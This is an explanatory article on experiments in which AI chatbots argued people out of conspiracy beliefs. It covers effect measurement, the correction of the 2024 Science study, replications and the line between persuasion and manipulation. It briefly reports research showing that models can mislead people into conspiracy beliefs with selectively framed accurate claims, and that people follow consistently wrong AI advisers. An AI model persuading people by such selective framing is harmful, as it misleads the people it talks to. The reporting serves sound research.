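# Experiments in which AI dialogue changed beliefs and found common ground

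## How the experiments measure a changed mind, and what would count as changing it by argument

A large language model is a computer program that writes replies to what a person types; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Since 2023, psychologists and political scientists have used these models as conversation partners in experiments on belief. In a common design, a member of the public states something they believe, discusses it with the model for several minutes, and then reports how strongly they still believe it. Researchers have tried this with conspiracy theories, political opinions and forecasts. In related work, a model drafts statements that a divided group might endorse.

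To understand the results, readers need some idea of how a rating on a scale becomes an "effect" and how being persuaded by an argument differs from changing one's mind for other reasons.

### Beliefs, attitudes and core values

The belief that a government concealed deaths from a vaccine is a factual belief, because it is either true or false and death registers and internal documents can provide evidence about it. Opposition to compulsory vaccination is an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a policy, person or group. Both may stem from the conviction that people should decide for themselves what enters their bodies. That conviction is a core value if the person considers it important in itself, rather than because of what it leads to.

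Factual beliefs, attitudes and core values are often linked, which is why experimenters hope that changing one will change the others. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, points out that these theories have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. Yet a person may stop believing that a Jewish cabal runs the banks and still dislike Jews, so a survey has to ask about the attitude separately. Core values raise a further difficulty, because no document could show that bodily freedom matters less than public health. An argument can still influence a value, for instance by showing that it conflicts with another value the person holds. But it is much clearer what it means for evidence to persuade someone about vaccine deaths than about a value.

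### From two ratings to a treatment effect

These experiments usually measure belief with a slider. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their reasons. A language model condensed each answer into a short statement, called the focal belief. Participants rated this statement before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or above.

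This procedure lets people discuss the theory they actually hold instead of one from a researcher's list, but it creates two problems. The condensed statement often contains the evidence the person cited, so a lower rating might mean only that the person had come to doubt that evidence. Writing out one's evidence can also prompt doubts before the model replies. Costello and colleagues checked for both problems. The effect held in one condition where the statement left out the cited evidence and in another where participants gave their first rating before elaborating.

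A person's rating can fall between two measurements even if the conversation had no effect. People who enter a study because they gave a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the second time, because some of the first ratings were high by chance. This is called regression to the mean. Researchers can account for it by randomly assigning people to the conversation being tested or to something else, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. The later difference between the groups, called the treatment effect, reflects the conversation plus some chance variation, the size of which researchers can estimate statistically.

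For comparison, researchers often use a control conversation, in which the same AI discusses an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues used three topics: the American medical system, firefighters, and whether cats or dogs make better companions. Control participants also talk to an AI and rate their belief twice, so regression to the mean affects both groups and cancels out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. Subtraction does not remove the effect of wanting to give the expected answer, because a person who has just read several messages explaining why a theory is false can guess the purpose of the second rating, while a person who has been chatting about cats probably cannot. Dropout can also bias the comparison, since a treated group that has lost its most irritated members no longer resembles the control group. In this experiment, only 26 people left without giving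 a second rating, while 903 stayed in the analysis.

Some experiments compare the full conversation with a version that lacks one ingredient, and there the treatment effect measures what the ingredient contributes.

Suppose a treated group's score falls from 80 to 63 while a control group's falls from 80 to 79. The treated group's total drop is 17 points, or 21% of its starting score. The treatment effect is 16 points, because the control group lost a point without hearing any argument. The percentage also depends on the starting score, since 16 points is 20% of 80 but 27% of 60.

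A third way of reporting the effect divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings scatter around their average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the 16-point effect is 0.8 standard deviations, which papers write as *d* = 0.8 (or *g*, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples). Readers can then compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a slider. But *d* also depends on the spread of the ratings, so the same 16 points become *d* = 1.07 if the standard deviation is 15. A study that admits only people above the midpoint narrows the range of its first ratings, which can make *d* larger than it would be in the general public.

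All of these are averages. A mean fall of 17 points could come from everyone moving 17 points, or from a quarter of the group dropping from 80 to 12 while the rest didn't change. The share of people who end up below 50 helps distinguish such cases.

### What researchers expected before 2024

Few psychologists would have predicted a 16-point effect from a short exchange of facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, summarise and then test the prevailing view that facts are the wrong way to change conspiracy beliefs. On this view, the beliefs serve psychological needs for control over one's surroundings, certainty, security and a sense of being unusual. A person who depends on a belief in this way has a motive to ignore evidence against it, and loyalty to a group of fellow believers adds another. Believers can also read any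 official denial as part of the cover-up.

Earlier attempts at correction gave the account some support. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review by O'Mahony and colleagues, covered 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions had not changed conspiracy beliefs. University College Cork, announcing the review in *Most existing methods to tackle conspiracy beliefs are ineffective, study finds* (2023), said that fact-based counterarguments "don't work" and that training in critical thinking was more promising. Experts still disagree about whether corrections work on misinformation about science. Butler and colleagues disputed Chan and Albarracin's finding that attempts to debunk it fail on average, and Chan and Albarracin restated the finding in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*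 (2025).

*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a more recent meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz of the University of Salzburg, is the largest summary. It pools 273 effect sizes from 56 samples totaling 27,996 people. The average effect was *g* = 0.16, with a 95% credible range from 0.12 to 0.20. On a slider with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a shift of about 3 points.

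Some of the interventions behind that average worked quite well, while others barely changed beliefs or even seemed to strengthen them, Stasielowicz told Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Checking a theory's specific claims, such as its dates, quotations and numbers, tended to do better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. This is hard to square with the Cork announcement three years earlier. It also makes the small average weak evidence that facts don't change minds, since many of the corrections may simply have been poor. Costello and colleagues had similarly proposed that two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, often a lot of it, and that a standard rebuttal misses most of it.

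The older studies were also weak. The meta-analysis rates 82% of them at high risk of bias. Dolan says this is largely because researchers can hardly hide the purpose of an intervention from people reading arguments against a conspiracy theory. Many of the studies had too few participants to detect a small effect reliably, and the vast majority measured belief only immediately after the intervention. The AI experiments have larger samples, but participants can still guess their purpose.

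As first published, the two main experiments of 2024 had standardised effects of 1.15 and 0.79, several times the meta-analytic average. Measurement probably accounts for part of that gap. The AI conversations aimed every argument at the one belief on the slider, and Stasielowicz found larger effects when an intervention directly addressed the belief being measured. But he also found smaller effects in studies that relied on a single question, as the AI experiments do. That would tend to narrow the gap, so nobody can say from these figures how much of it comes from measurement.

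### Persuasion, manipulation and four tests

A fall of 16 points could have different causes. People may have read the evidence, judged it to be good and revised their view. They may also have deferred to the AI because they assumed it must be right, or grown tired of disagreeing.

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and leaving them to judge. Philosophers contrast it with coercion, which works by force or threat, and with manipulation, which has proved hard to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) reviews the main definitions and finds problems with each. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious, and most people would call them manipulative. Other philosophers define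 manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason that looks like a good one. This also excludes nagging, which need not deceive anyone. Definitions based on pressure include nagging but leave out quiet deception. Moti Gorin argues that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, so it can work through a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work, and treats acts as more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clear cases.

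The popular definition of manipulation as "bypassing reason" is also too broad. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives testimony as a counterexample. People accept much of what others tell them, such as a stranger's directions, without consciously weighing it, and this is hardly manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another counterexample, dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer almost no evidence about what the candidate is like from day to day.

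Non-rational influence changes a belief by means other than giving the person reasons that bear on whether it is true. Charm and fatigue can both work this way, and much of this influence is harmless. Manipulation is a narrower category of deliberate influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or otherwise getting them to respond badly to the reasons they have. Writers on AI draw the line in roughly the same place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion requires transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

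Researchers can't use a slider to measure directly whether argument changed a belief. They can alter one feature of the conversation and see whether the effect changes, and the philosophical accounts suggest four alterations to try. Passing one of these tests doesn't establish that argument changed the belief. For example, a salesman who announces his aim and quotes only accurate, hand-picked figures hides neither his purpose nor his evidence, but he may still be misleading his customer.

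In the content test, researchers remove the evidence and check whether the effect disappears. Costello and colleagues told a model to persuade people without evidence, counterargument or reasoning, though it still said that the conspiracy theory was false. Of all the changes they tried, only this one substantially reduced the effect. That makes it hard to attribute most of the effect to warmth or mere attention. But it does not show that people weighed what they read, because a dense run of names and figures can impress readers who check none of them, or wear down their objections.

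The source test keeps the words the same and changes who people think is speaking. If belief falls only when people think they are talking to a machine, the machine's reputation explains part of the change. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which it made no difference whether people perceived the AI as a machine or as a person. This is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines in particular, though they may still defer to anyone who sounds well informed.

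Deferring to an adviser with a good record is sensible, provided the trust depends on that record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two models as equally persuasive. In a further experiment, people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones, 83% against 65%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the human advisers wrote their own arguments and so the wording differed too.

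In the truth test, researchers check whether true claims persuade more than false ones. People who respond to evidence should, on the whole, move further when the better evidence is on the model's side. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only among participants who were already very confident in their own answers. But people may be responding to evidence even when true claims have no advantage, since someone who reads an invented statistic, cannot check it and adjusts their view has reasoned properly from bad material. An advantage can also mislead, because some wrong answers in this study were hard for the advisers to defend coherently, and a reader who responded only to fluency would then favour the truth.

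Checking each statement for accuracy does not rule out a misleading argument. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model told to use only accurate claims could still argue somewhat convincingly for a conspiracy theory by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The paper distinguishes the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. The truth test hardly applies to core values, because there is no agreed answer to score the arguments against.

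The disclosure test comes from the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. The experimenter tells people beforehand what the AI is trying to do and checks whether the effect persists. It did when Costello and colleagues warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim. Open pressure, such as nagging, would also pass this test. And people who know the AI's aim still don't know its method, including which facts it left out. If disclosure did shrink an effect, the reason would be unclear, because people may sensibly discount an advocate's claims or may just resist changing their minds.

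## The conversations that lowered belief in conspiracy theories

In early 2024, Costello and colleagues ran two experiments in which an AI model tried to argue people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. *Science* published the results that September as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. In June 2026 the journal warned readers about errors in the dataset and in the screening of participants, and on 29 September 2026 the researchers released corrected data. The main result, a fall in belief of about 20%, has held up so far. Most of the detailed figures below come from the 2024 accepted manuscript, which predates the correction.

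### What the participants did

The participants were American adults who take online surveys for pay. Quotas matched them to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, but not on politics. In the first study, nearly twice as many called themselves Democrats as Republicans.

Each person described a conspiracy theory they found credible and then the evidence that had led them to it. One participant thought the moon landings had taken place in a film studio, because the Van Allen radiation belts would have killed the astronauts and no other country had managed a landing. Other doubters pointed to the flag's movement or the lack of stars in the sky. A leaflet explaining the flag would not have addressed this participant's concern about radiation.

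GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models, turned each answer into a single sentence that stated the theory and left out the evidence. Participants rated this focal belief from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50, anyone who said the sentence misrepresented them, and anyone whose answer GPT-4 Turbo judged not to describe a conspiracy theory. Costello classified 200 of the statements himself and mostly agreed with the model.

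The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking conversation and 40% to a control conversation. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. For the debunking group, the researchers gave the model each participant's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. The conversation opened with the participant's own written case, so the model could address their specific evidence from its first reply. The three rounds of messages took 8.4 minutes on average. The model did not browse the web, and its replies were often hundreds of words long, with lists and headings. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

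In one of the three control conversations, the AI argued with people about their preference for cats or dogs. Conspiracy beliefs in that group changed about as little as in the groups that chatted about firefighters or medical care. Arguing with an AI for eight minutes therefore does not seem to weaken people's beliefs in general.

### The average effect in each study

In Study 1, run in January 2024 with 774 participants by the manuscript's count, average belief fell by 21% in the debunking group, from about 84 to about 66, and by 1% in the control group. The treatment effect was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The debunking group's average moved from above 75, which the scale labelled "probably true", to between that label and "uncertain". After the conversation, 27.4% of the debunking group were below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

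In Study 1, participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire, the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, before naming their own. Reading that list may have prompted some people to claim a belief they hardly held, which should be easier to change. For Study 2, in February and March 2024, Costello and colleagues dropped the list. They also defined conspiracy theories for participants instead of asking outright which ones they believed, and they disabled pasting so that participants couldn't submit a chatbot's answer. The treatment effect was 12.3 points, with an interval from 10.1 to 14.7. Belief fell by 19% in the debunking group and by 3% in the control group.

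The second effect is smaller than the first, and chance would not often produce a difference this large. Several things changed between the studies, so it is hard to say why. The list of theories may have inflated the first result.

Asking people to write out their theory might have affected their belief ratings. Costello and colleagues checked this with 303 people in Study 1 whose theory closely matched an item on a questionnaire they had filled in before writing anything. On that item, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 12.0 points relative to the control.

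A small additional sample is weaker evidence, although the researchers describe it as a replication in the manuscript. They recruited it through Lucid, a supplier whose respondents are less attentive, and only 211 of the 901 people who entered passed the attention checks. Belief ratings among the 101 believers in the final analysis fell by 11.0 points. All of them had the debunking conversation, so there was no control group for comparison. Judging by the controls in the main studies, their ratings would probably have fallen by a point or two without it.

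When the researchers contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months, belief had stayed at its lower level.

### The errors and the correction

In May 2026 the researchers told *Science* that they had found problems, and the following month the journal published an expression of concern, a formal warning, milder than a retraction, that a paper is under examination. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, someone had alerted the researchers to inconsistencies that made some of the published values hard to reproduce from the public dataset. The researchers traced the inconsistencies to analysis code that had not applied the screening rules as the manuscript described them, and to an error in merging code that had added extra rows to the published data.

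The manuscript itself shows signs of the first problem. Its abstract gives a total of 2,190 conspiracy believers, but the methods section lists 774 in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327. The gender breakdown for Study 2 adds up to only 1,407. That is 90.6% of 1,553, which matches the share of people who said the AI had summarised their theory accurately. So the 1,553 may include people the researchers say they excluded, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

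The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and said that the results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change, but he declined to give details during the review. Four months earlier, the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had awarded the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize.

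On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) published corrected data in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, replacing the files they had deposited two years earlier. Screening now leaves 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave a rating both before and after the conversation. The new files also record which attempt the researchers kept when someone took part more than once. In the revised abstract, the researchers still report a reduction in belief of about 20% and claim that the effect lasted two months and spread to other theories.

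The description of the new files gives no corrected values to replace the 16.8 and 12.3 points. A larger package on Zenodo, a public research archive, contains the detailed record of changes, the code and new supplementary materials. One change affects the margins of error. According to the manuscript, the researchers used robust standard errors, which don't assume that ratings vary equally in both groups. The original code used the simpler kind, and the correction follows the code. The choice of standard error can widen or narrow the confidence intervals, but it doesn't change the estimates.

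The known errors probably weaken the main finding only slightly. They concern which people and rows belonged in the analysis, and don't involve the random assignment, which makes the comparison between the groups fair. The corrected total is about 7% below the original, and removing 7% of a sample would rarely produce or eliminate an effect of 12 to 17 points. The smaller results, such as those for single topics or for the most committed believers, are based on far fewer people and could change more.

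The statement that nothing important changed still comes from the researchers themselves. *Science* was evaluating their corrected analysis in June, and as of early October 2026 it does not appear to have announced an outcome. Other researchers can now run the analysis themselves.

### Which theories and which people

The most common theories concerned the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the concealment of aliens, followed by COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Costello and colleagues used a computer to sort the statements into clusters of similar theories, though 29% fitted no cluster. The conversations significantly lowered belief in 11 of the 12 types of theory that each made up more than 1% of the sample.

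The differences between types of theory were no larger than chance could explain, but many of the groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that the conversations work equally well on all of them. For example, only about 100 people chose a theory about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Belief still fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group for that theory and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19, both politically charged subjects in 2024.

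The effect depended more clearly on how much the theory mattered to the person. In Study 2, participants rated the theory's importance to their beliefs or their understanding of the world from 0 to 8, and the effect shrank as importance rose. Among people who gave the highest rating, it was 5.8 points, about half the average and barely distinguishable from zero (interval 0.3 to 11.4). A second method, which uses machine learning to estimate the effect for each combination of personal traits, put the typical effect for this group at 9.7 points, still smaller than for other participants. This figure may be higher because such methods tend to pull estimates for unusual groups towards the average.

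General belief in conspiracy theories mattered less. People in the top tenth on the questionnaire endorsed nearly all of its 15 theories, from staged moon landings to a secret world government, yet their belief in the theory they discussed with the AI still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between their drop and everyone else's was not statistically significant.

People who trusted AI or institutions more also changed their minds more. Costello and colleagues estimated a typical effect of 9.8 points even for those with minimal trust in AI, so trust cannot account for the whole effect. People who trust a source have good reason to give its claims more weight, but they may also be less inclined to check them, and either could explain the pattern.

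All the participants had agreed to take a survey and passed a writing test. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the conversations would work on people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups. Many such people would presumably never start the conversation.

### Beliefs that nobody had discussed

In Study 1, participants filled in the questionnaire again after the conversation. Excluding items that matched the theory they had discussed, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. The average could not fall far because much of the questionnaire covers theories that a given person never believed. For theories a person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after debunking and by 3.3 after a control conversation.

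This spillover is harder to interpret than the main effect, because a person who hears good evidence about the Kennedy assassination learns nothing from it about Princess Diana's death. They may have picked up a habit of looking for other explanations of suspicious facts, or they may have become more sceptical of conspiracy claims in general, including well-founded ones.

Study 1 included a partial check on whether people had become better judges of conspiracy theories. Its questionnaire included three real conspiracies, among them the CIA's MK Ultra experiments and one by the tobacco industry. Better judgment should have widened the gap between belief in the true conspiracies and belief in the false ones. The gap widened by 1.5 points, just short of statistical significance. Belief in the false ones fell by nearly 5 points relative to the control group, so belief in the true ones probably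 fell too, by perhaps 3 points. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from slightly different analyses. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the true items carelessly because they were in a list of mostly false ones. General scepticism seems at least as likely to explain much of the spillover.

In Study 2, people said they were more willing after the debunking conversation to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. These effects were about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness to join a protest supporting the theory did not change significantly, but few people had wanted to join one beforehand.

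### The accuracy of the rebuttals

Language models sometimes invent facts, so the conversations could have replaced one false belief with others. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from example conversations covering 11 major types of theory. The checker rated 127 true and one misleading, and found no political bias.

That is a good score, but the sample was small compared with the thousands of conversations the researchers collected. The checker also judged only individual claims, so it did not assess what the model left out. For most of these theories that is a modest concern, because the model was arguing for the conclusion the evidence supports.

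A few participants named a theory that was true, such as MK Ultra or the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and the researchers had instructed the model to argue against these too. Belief in these theories rose by 6.5 points, but fewer than 20 people named one, and the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The model may have argued weakly against the true theories or conceded them, in which case participants could have been following its lead. Belief fell by 16.3 points for theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated most implausible, and by 5.5 points, which was not significant, for those it rated fairly plausible. So the effect was largest where the model had the best case. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of the subject influenced both its arguments and its plausibility ratings.

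### Did people just give the answer the researchers wanted?

Some participants may have lowered their ratings out of politeness, or because they thought they were being paid to. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and the comparison with the control group does not correct for it.

The two-month follow-up is some evidence against this explanation, because a participant who was only being polite would have had to remember the approved answer, or work it out again, two months later. The spillover to other conspiracy theories is weaker evidence, since a person eager to please could easily give lower ratings to a whole list of them.

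Better evidence comes from a later experiment that Costello described to Nautilus. The researchers told participants that the AI would try to talk them out of their theory, and asked them to try to convince the AI that the theory was true. Participants who wanted to be helpful now had conflicting cues, because conceding meant losing an argument the researchers had asked them to win. If politeness had produced most of the original effect, this framing should have changed its size, but Costello said the conversations worked just as well.

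A measure that required participants to give something up would be stronger evidence. In the second half of Study 2, the researchers tried to get one by asking participants whether they would sign a petition against their own theory. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, and many of them did not clearly oppose the theory. One participant who believed that the government was hiding aliens received a petition demanding more openness about aliens. Other people judged 404 of the petitions, and a majority of judges thought the petition opposed the theory in only 49% of cases. The researchers abandoned the measure, so all the evidence from 2024 consists of what people reported about their own beliefs and intentions. Demand effects probably explain a few points of the drop in belief, but it is hard to see how they could explain most of it.

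### Attempts to repeat the result

Several later experiments found the same thing, although most of them share authors with the first. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tried eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants, and most versions lowered belief. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment on 955 people in which the effect held when they thought the AI was human.

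Two further experiments tested the chatbot on conspiracy theories about events that had just happened. The first, described in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, took place in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and had 789 participants. The second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* gives a total of 1,514 participants for the two and reports that the chatbot could counter such theories while they were still emerging. Theories this new are harder to rebut. As David Rand pointed out, there are decades of published rebuttals to the moon landing theories, all of which a model can draw on, but almost none exist days after a shooting, and the chatbot sometimes had to say that the answer was not yet known. These experiments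 also used Google's Gemini models, so the effect does not depend on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced.

There is less independent evidence. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not involved in the research, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. This is encouraging, particularly because Nyhan thinks journals should rerun every analysis before accepting a paper. But Retraction Watch doesn't give the experiments' sample sizes or effect sizes, and without them nobody can judge how closely the results matched.

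In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, another team had a chatbot prompt believers to think about the uncertainties in their theory, and the believers' conviction weakened afterwards. This supports the broader idea that a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, but the study is not a replication, because its intervention centered on reflection instead of rebuttal.

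The one null result comes from Conway's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*. Conway recruited 25 people who had supported Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the result. Fifteen discussed election fraud with a chatbot for three rounds, and ten discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero in both groups on every measure.

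With only 25 participants, Conway's experiment had about a 50% chance of missing an effect as large as the one Costello and colleagues found for election fraud. Participants also rated the strength of their belief on a five-point scale, which may not register a small shift. The chatbot was gentler too, since Conway designed it to prompt reflection without directly contradicting people. Conway does not claim to have replicated or tested the earlier work. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports that conversations tailored to the person's own beliefs did reduce election denial, but all three researchers from the 2024 study also co-wrote that paper.

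### Most participants still believed

Conway took the null result as support for Pierre's theory that conspiracy beliefs grow out of mistrust of authorities and serve needs that facts don't meet. Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and other psychologists have also explained these beliefs by the needs they serve, and this view leads to a fair objection to the 2024 result. After the conversation, nearly three quarters of the debunking group in Study 1 were still at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. If participants had believed in order to feel more secure or in control, they presumably still wanted those things and might drift back to the old theory or pick up a new one.

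Costello and colleagues reply that the conversations hardly addressed those psychological needs. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the tactics in each transcript. According to the labels, which they warn nobody validated, the AI relied extensively on evidence and alternative explanations in 83% of conversations and seldom addressed psychological needs. If a belief rests mainly on a need, evidence alone should not lower it by a fifth, and the belief should recover after the conversation. They concede that needs may still play some part in why people come to believe such theories.

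The spillover results give them another argument, because people who had lost some confidence in one theory did not start believing others more, at least among the 15 on the questionnaire. This is some evidence against the idea that one conspiracy theory can simply replace another.

The weaker effect among people who called their theory extremely important is easier to explain if such beliefs meet a need for control or certainty, since these people would have the most to lose. They may equally have read more about the subject and had more evidence for the AI to answer in three rounds. Costello and colleagues did not measure participants' need for control or certainty before and after the conversation, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

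## Which part of the conversation changes minds

In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues compared a debunking conversation with a chat about something else. In the debunking conversation, GPT-4 Turbo supplied evidence, aimed it at the participant's own reasons, wrote at length and answered objections. Any of these might have lowered belief. Researchers have since varied such features separately, first with conspiracy theories and then, on a much larger scale, with political opinions.

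### Removing the evidence

*Just the Facts* is the most direct test of which part of the conversation changes minds. Costello and colleagues recruited 1,297 people and designed eight versions of the debunking conversation, all with GPT-4 as the partner. In one version, the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and in another they asked participants to debate it. (This is probably the debate that Costello described to Nautilus, so his account there doesn't count as separate evidence.) In other versions, they instructed the AI to offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, to keep its replies short, or to persuade without presenting counterevidence. The experiment also included the two checks on the rating procedure described earlier.

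Only the version without counterevidence failed to lower belief measurably more than an unrelated chat did. Simply learning that a knowledgeable machine disagreed did not measurably change people's minds.

The same result is good evidence that participants weren't just giving the answer the researchers wanted. In the version without counterevidence, the AI still kept telling people the theory was false, so they could guess that answer as easily as anyone else. If politeness had produced much of the original effect, a similar effect should have appeared in this version too.

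However, removing the evidence may also annoy participants who ask why the theory is false and get no reason, and that annoyance could cancel out a small effect of warmth or trust. So warmth may still help when the AI also gives evidence. Belief also fell when the AI offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, which suggests that warmth doesn't help much. Rand told the NZ Herald that the AI's polite manner was probably not an important factor.

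Belief also fell in the version with short replies, so being unable to keep up with hundreds of words of rebuttal can't be the only reason people give in. But the experiment was too small to show that short replies work as well as long ones. The analysis included 903 people, or about 100 per version if the groups were of similar size. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be 5 or 6 points, so the experiment could fail to detect that a version had lost a third of the effect.

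The effect also held in the disclosure test, but participants probably learned little from the warning that the AI aimed to change their minds. In the standard version, the AI opened by explaining why their theory was wrong, so most people must have understood its aim within a minute. Asking participants to debate the AI was a harder test, because it gave them a reason to defend their theory.

### Tactics inside the conversation

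Costello and colleagues also examined the AI's tactics with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Only reasoning-based tactics significantly accounted for the change in belief.

This finding agrees with the result of removing the evidence, but it is much weaker support. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the conversation, which spread curious and stubborn participants evenly across them. They did not randomly assign how much reasoning each person received within a version, which depended partly on the participant. Someone who asks detailed questions will draw more reasoning out of the model and may also be readier to change their mind. In that case, reasoning and belief change would go together even if the reasoning had no effect. The analysis could also have missed the effects of other tactics because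 the AI rarely used them.

Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. This is some evidence that the approach mattered, but people tend to explain their own changes of mind in flattering terms. The conversations also worked better on people who scored high in actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own views. This is more useful evidence, and it is what one would expect if people were weighing what they read. It is still only a correlation, and such people may also differ from others in education, trust and much else.

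### Who seemed to be speaking

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tests whether evidence persuades people only because an AI delivers it. People may see an AI as neutral, or assume that it has read everything. The researchers had 955 people discuss a questionable belief of theirs with GPT-4o for two rounds. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a conversational, human-sounding style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, and belief in other unsupported ideas, such as unconventional theories of disease, fell by about 6. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

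A non-significant difference can mean that the study was too small. Rand, in *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, adds that 506 of the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and that a Bayes factor strongly favoured no difference between the human and the AI. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence for "no difference".

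However, the label was not very convincing. When the researchers asked participants in the expert group who they had been talking to, only 45% described a human, according to PsyPost, while 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. If believing in a human partner changed the effect by 6 points, and fewer than half the group believed it, the average difference between the groups would be under 3 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

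*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, by another team, found such a difference among 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, for instance that someone had spread the virus deliberately. Belief fell by 12.9 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.1 among people who knew it was an AI, while it rose by 0.8 in the control group. The 5.9-point gap between the human and AI labels has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 9.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

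Participants in the human-label group rated their partner as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. In a mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for about 60% of the gap. This analysis has the same weakness as the one in *Just the Facts*, because people who have already been persuaded by a speaker may then judge that speaker as fair.

The label also may not explain the whole gap. The researchers used a second set of instructions to rewrite the model's replies as though a hurried human expert had typed them, with small grammatical mistakes and no compliments or rhetorical questions. If only the human-label group received the rewritten replies, the blunter writing might have been more persuasive regardless of the label. A human-sounding style had no such effect in the 955-person experiment, but the instructions in that experiment were not identical.

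In both experiments, belief fell even when people thought the speaker was human, which suggests that they weren't giving in just because it was a machine. In the COVID-19 study, belief fell further with a supposed human than with a supposed AI. The results conflict on whether the speaker's identity matters at all, and the larger experiment doesn't settle the question because many of its participants doubted what they were told about the speaker. Neither experiment used a source that people distrust. Esther Boissin, the first author of the larger study, told PsyPost that source effects may well appear elsewhere and that her team plans to try an adversarial or low-trust AI.

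### A conversation compared with a page of facts

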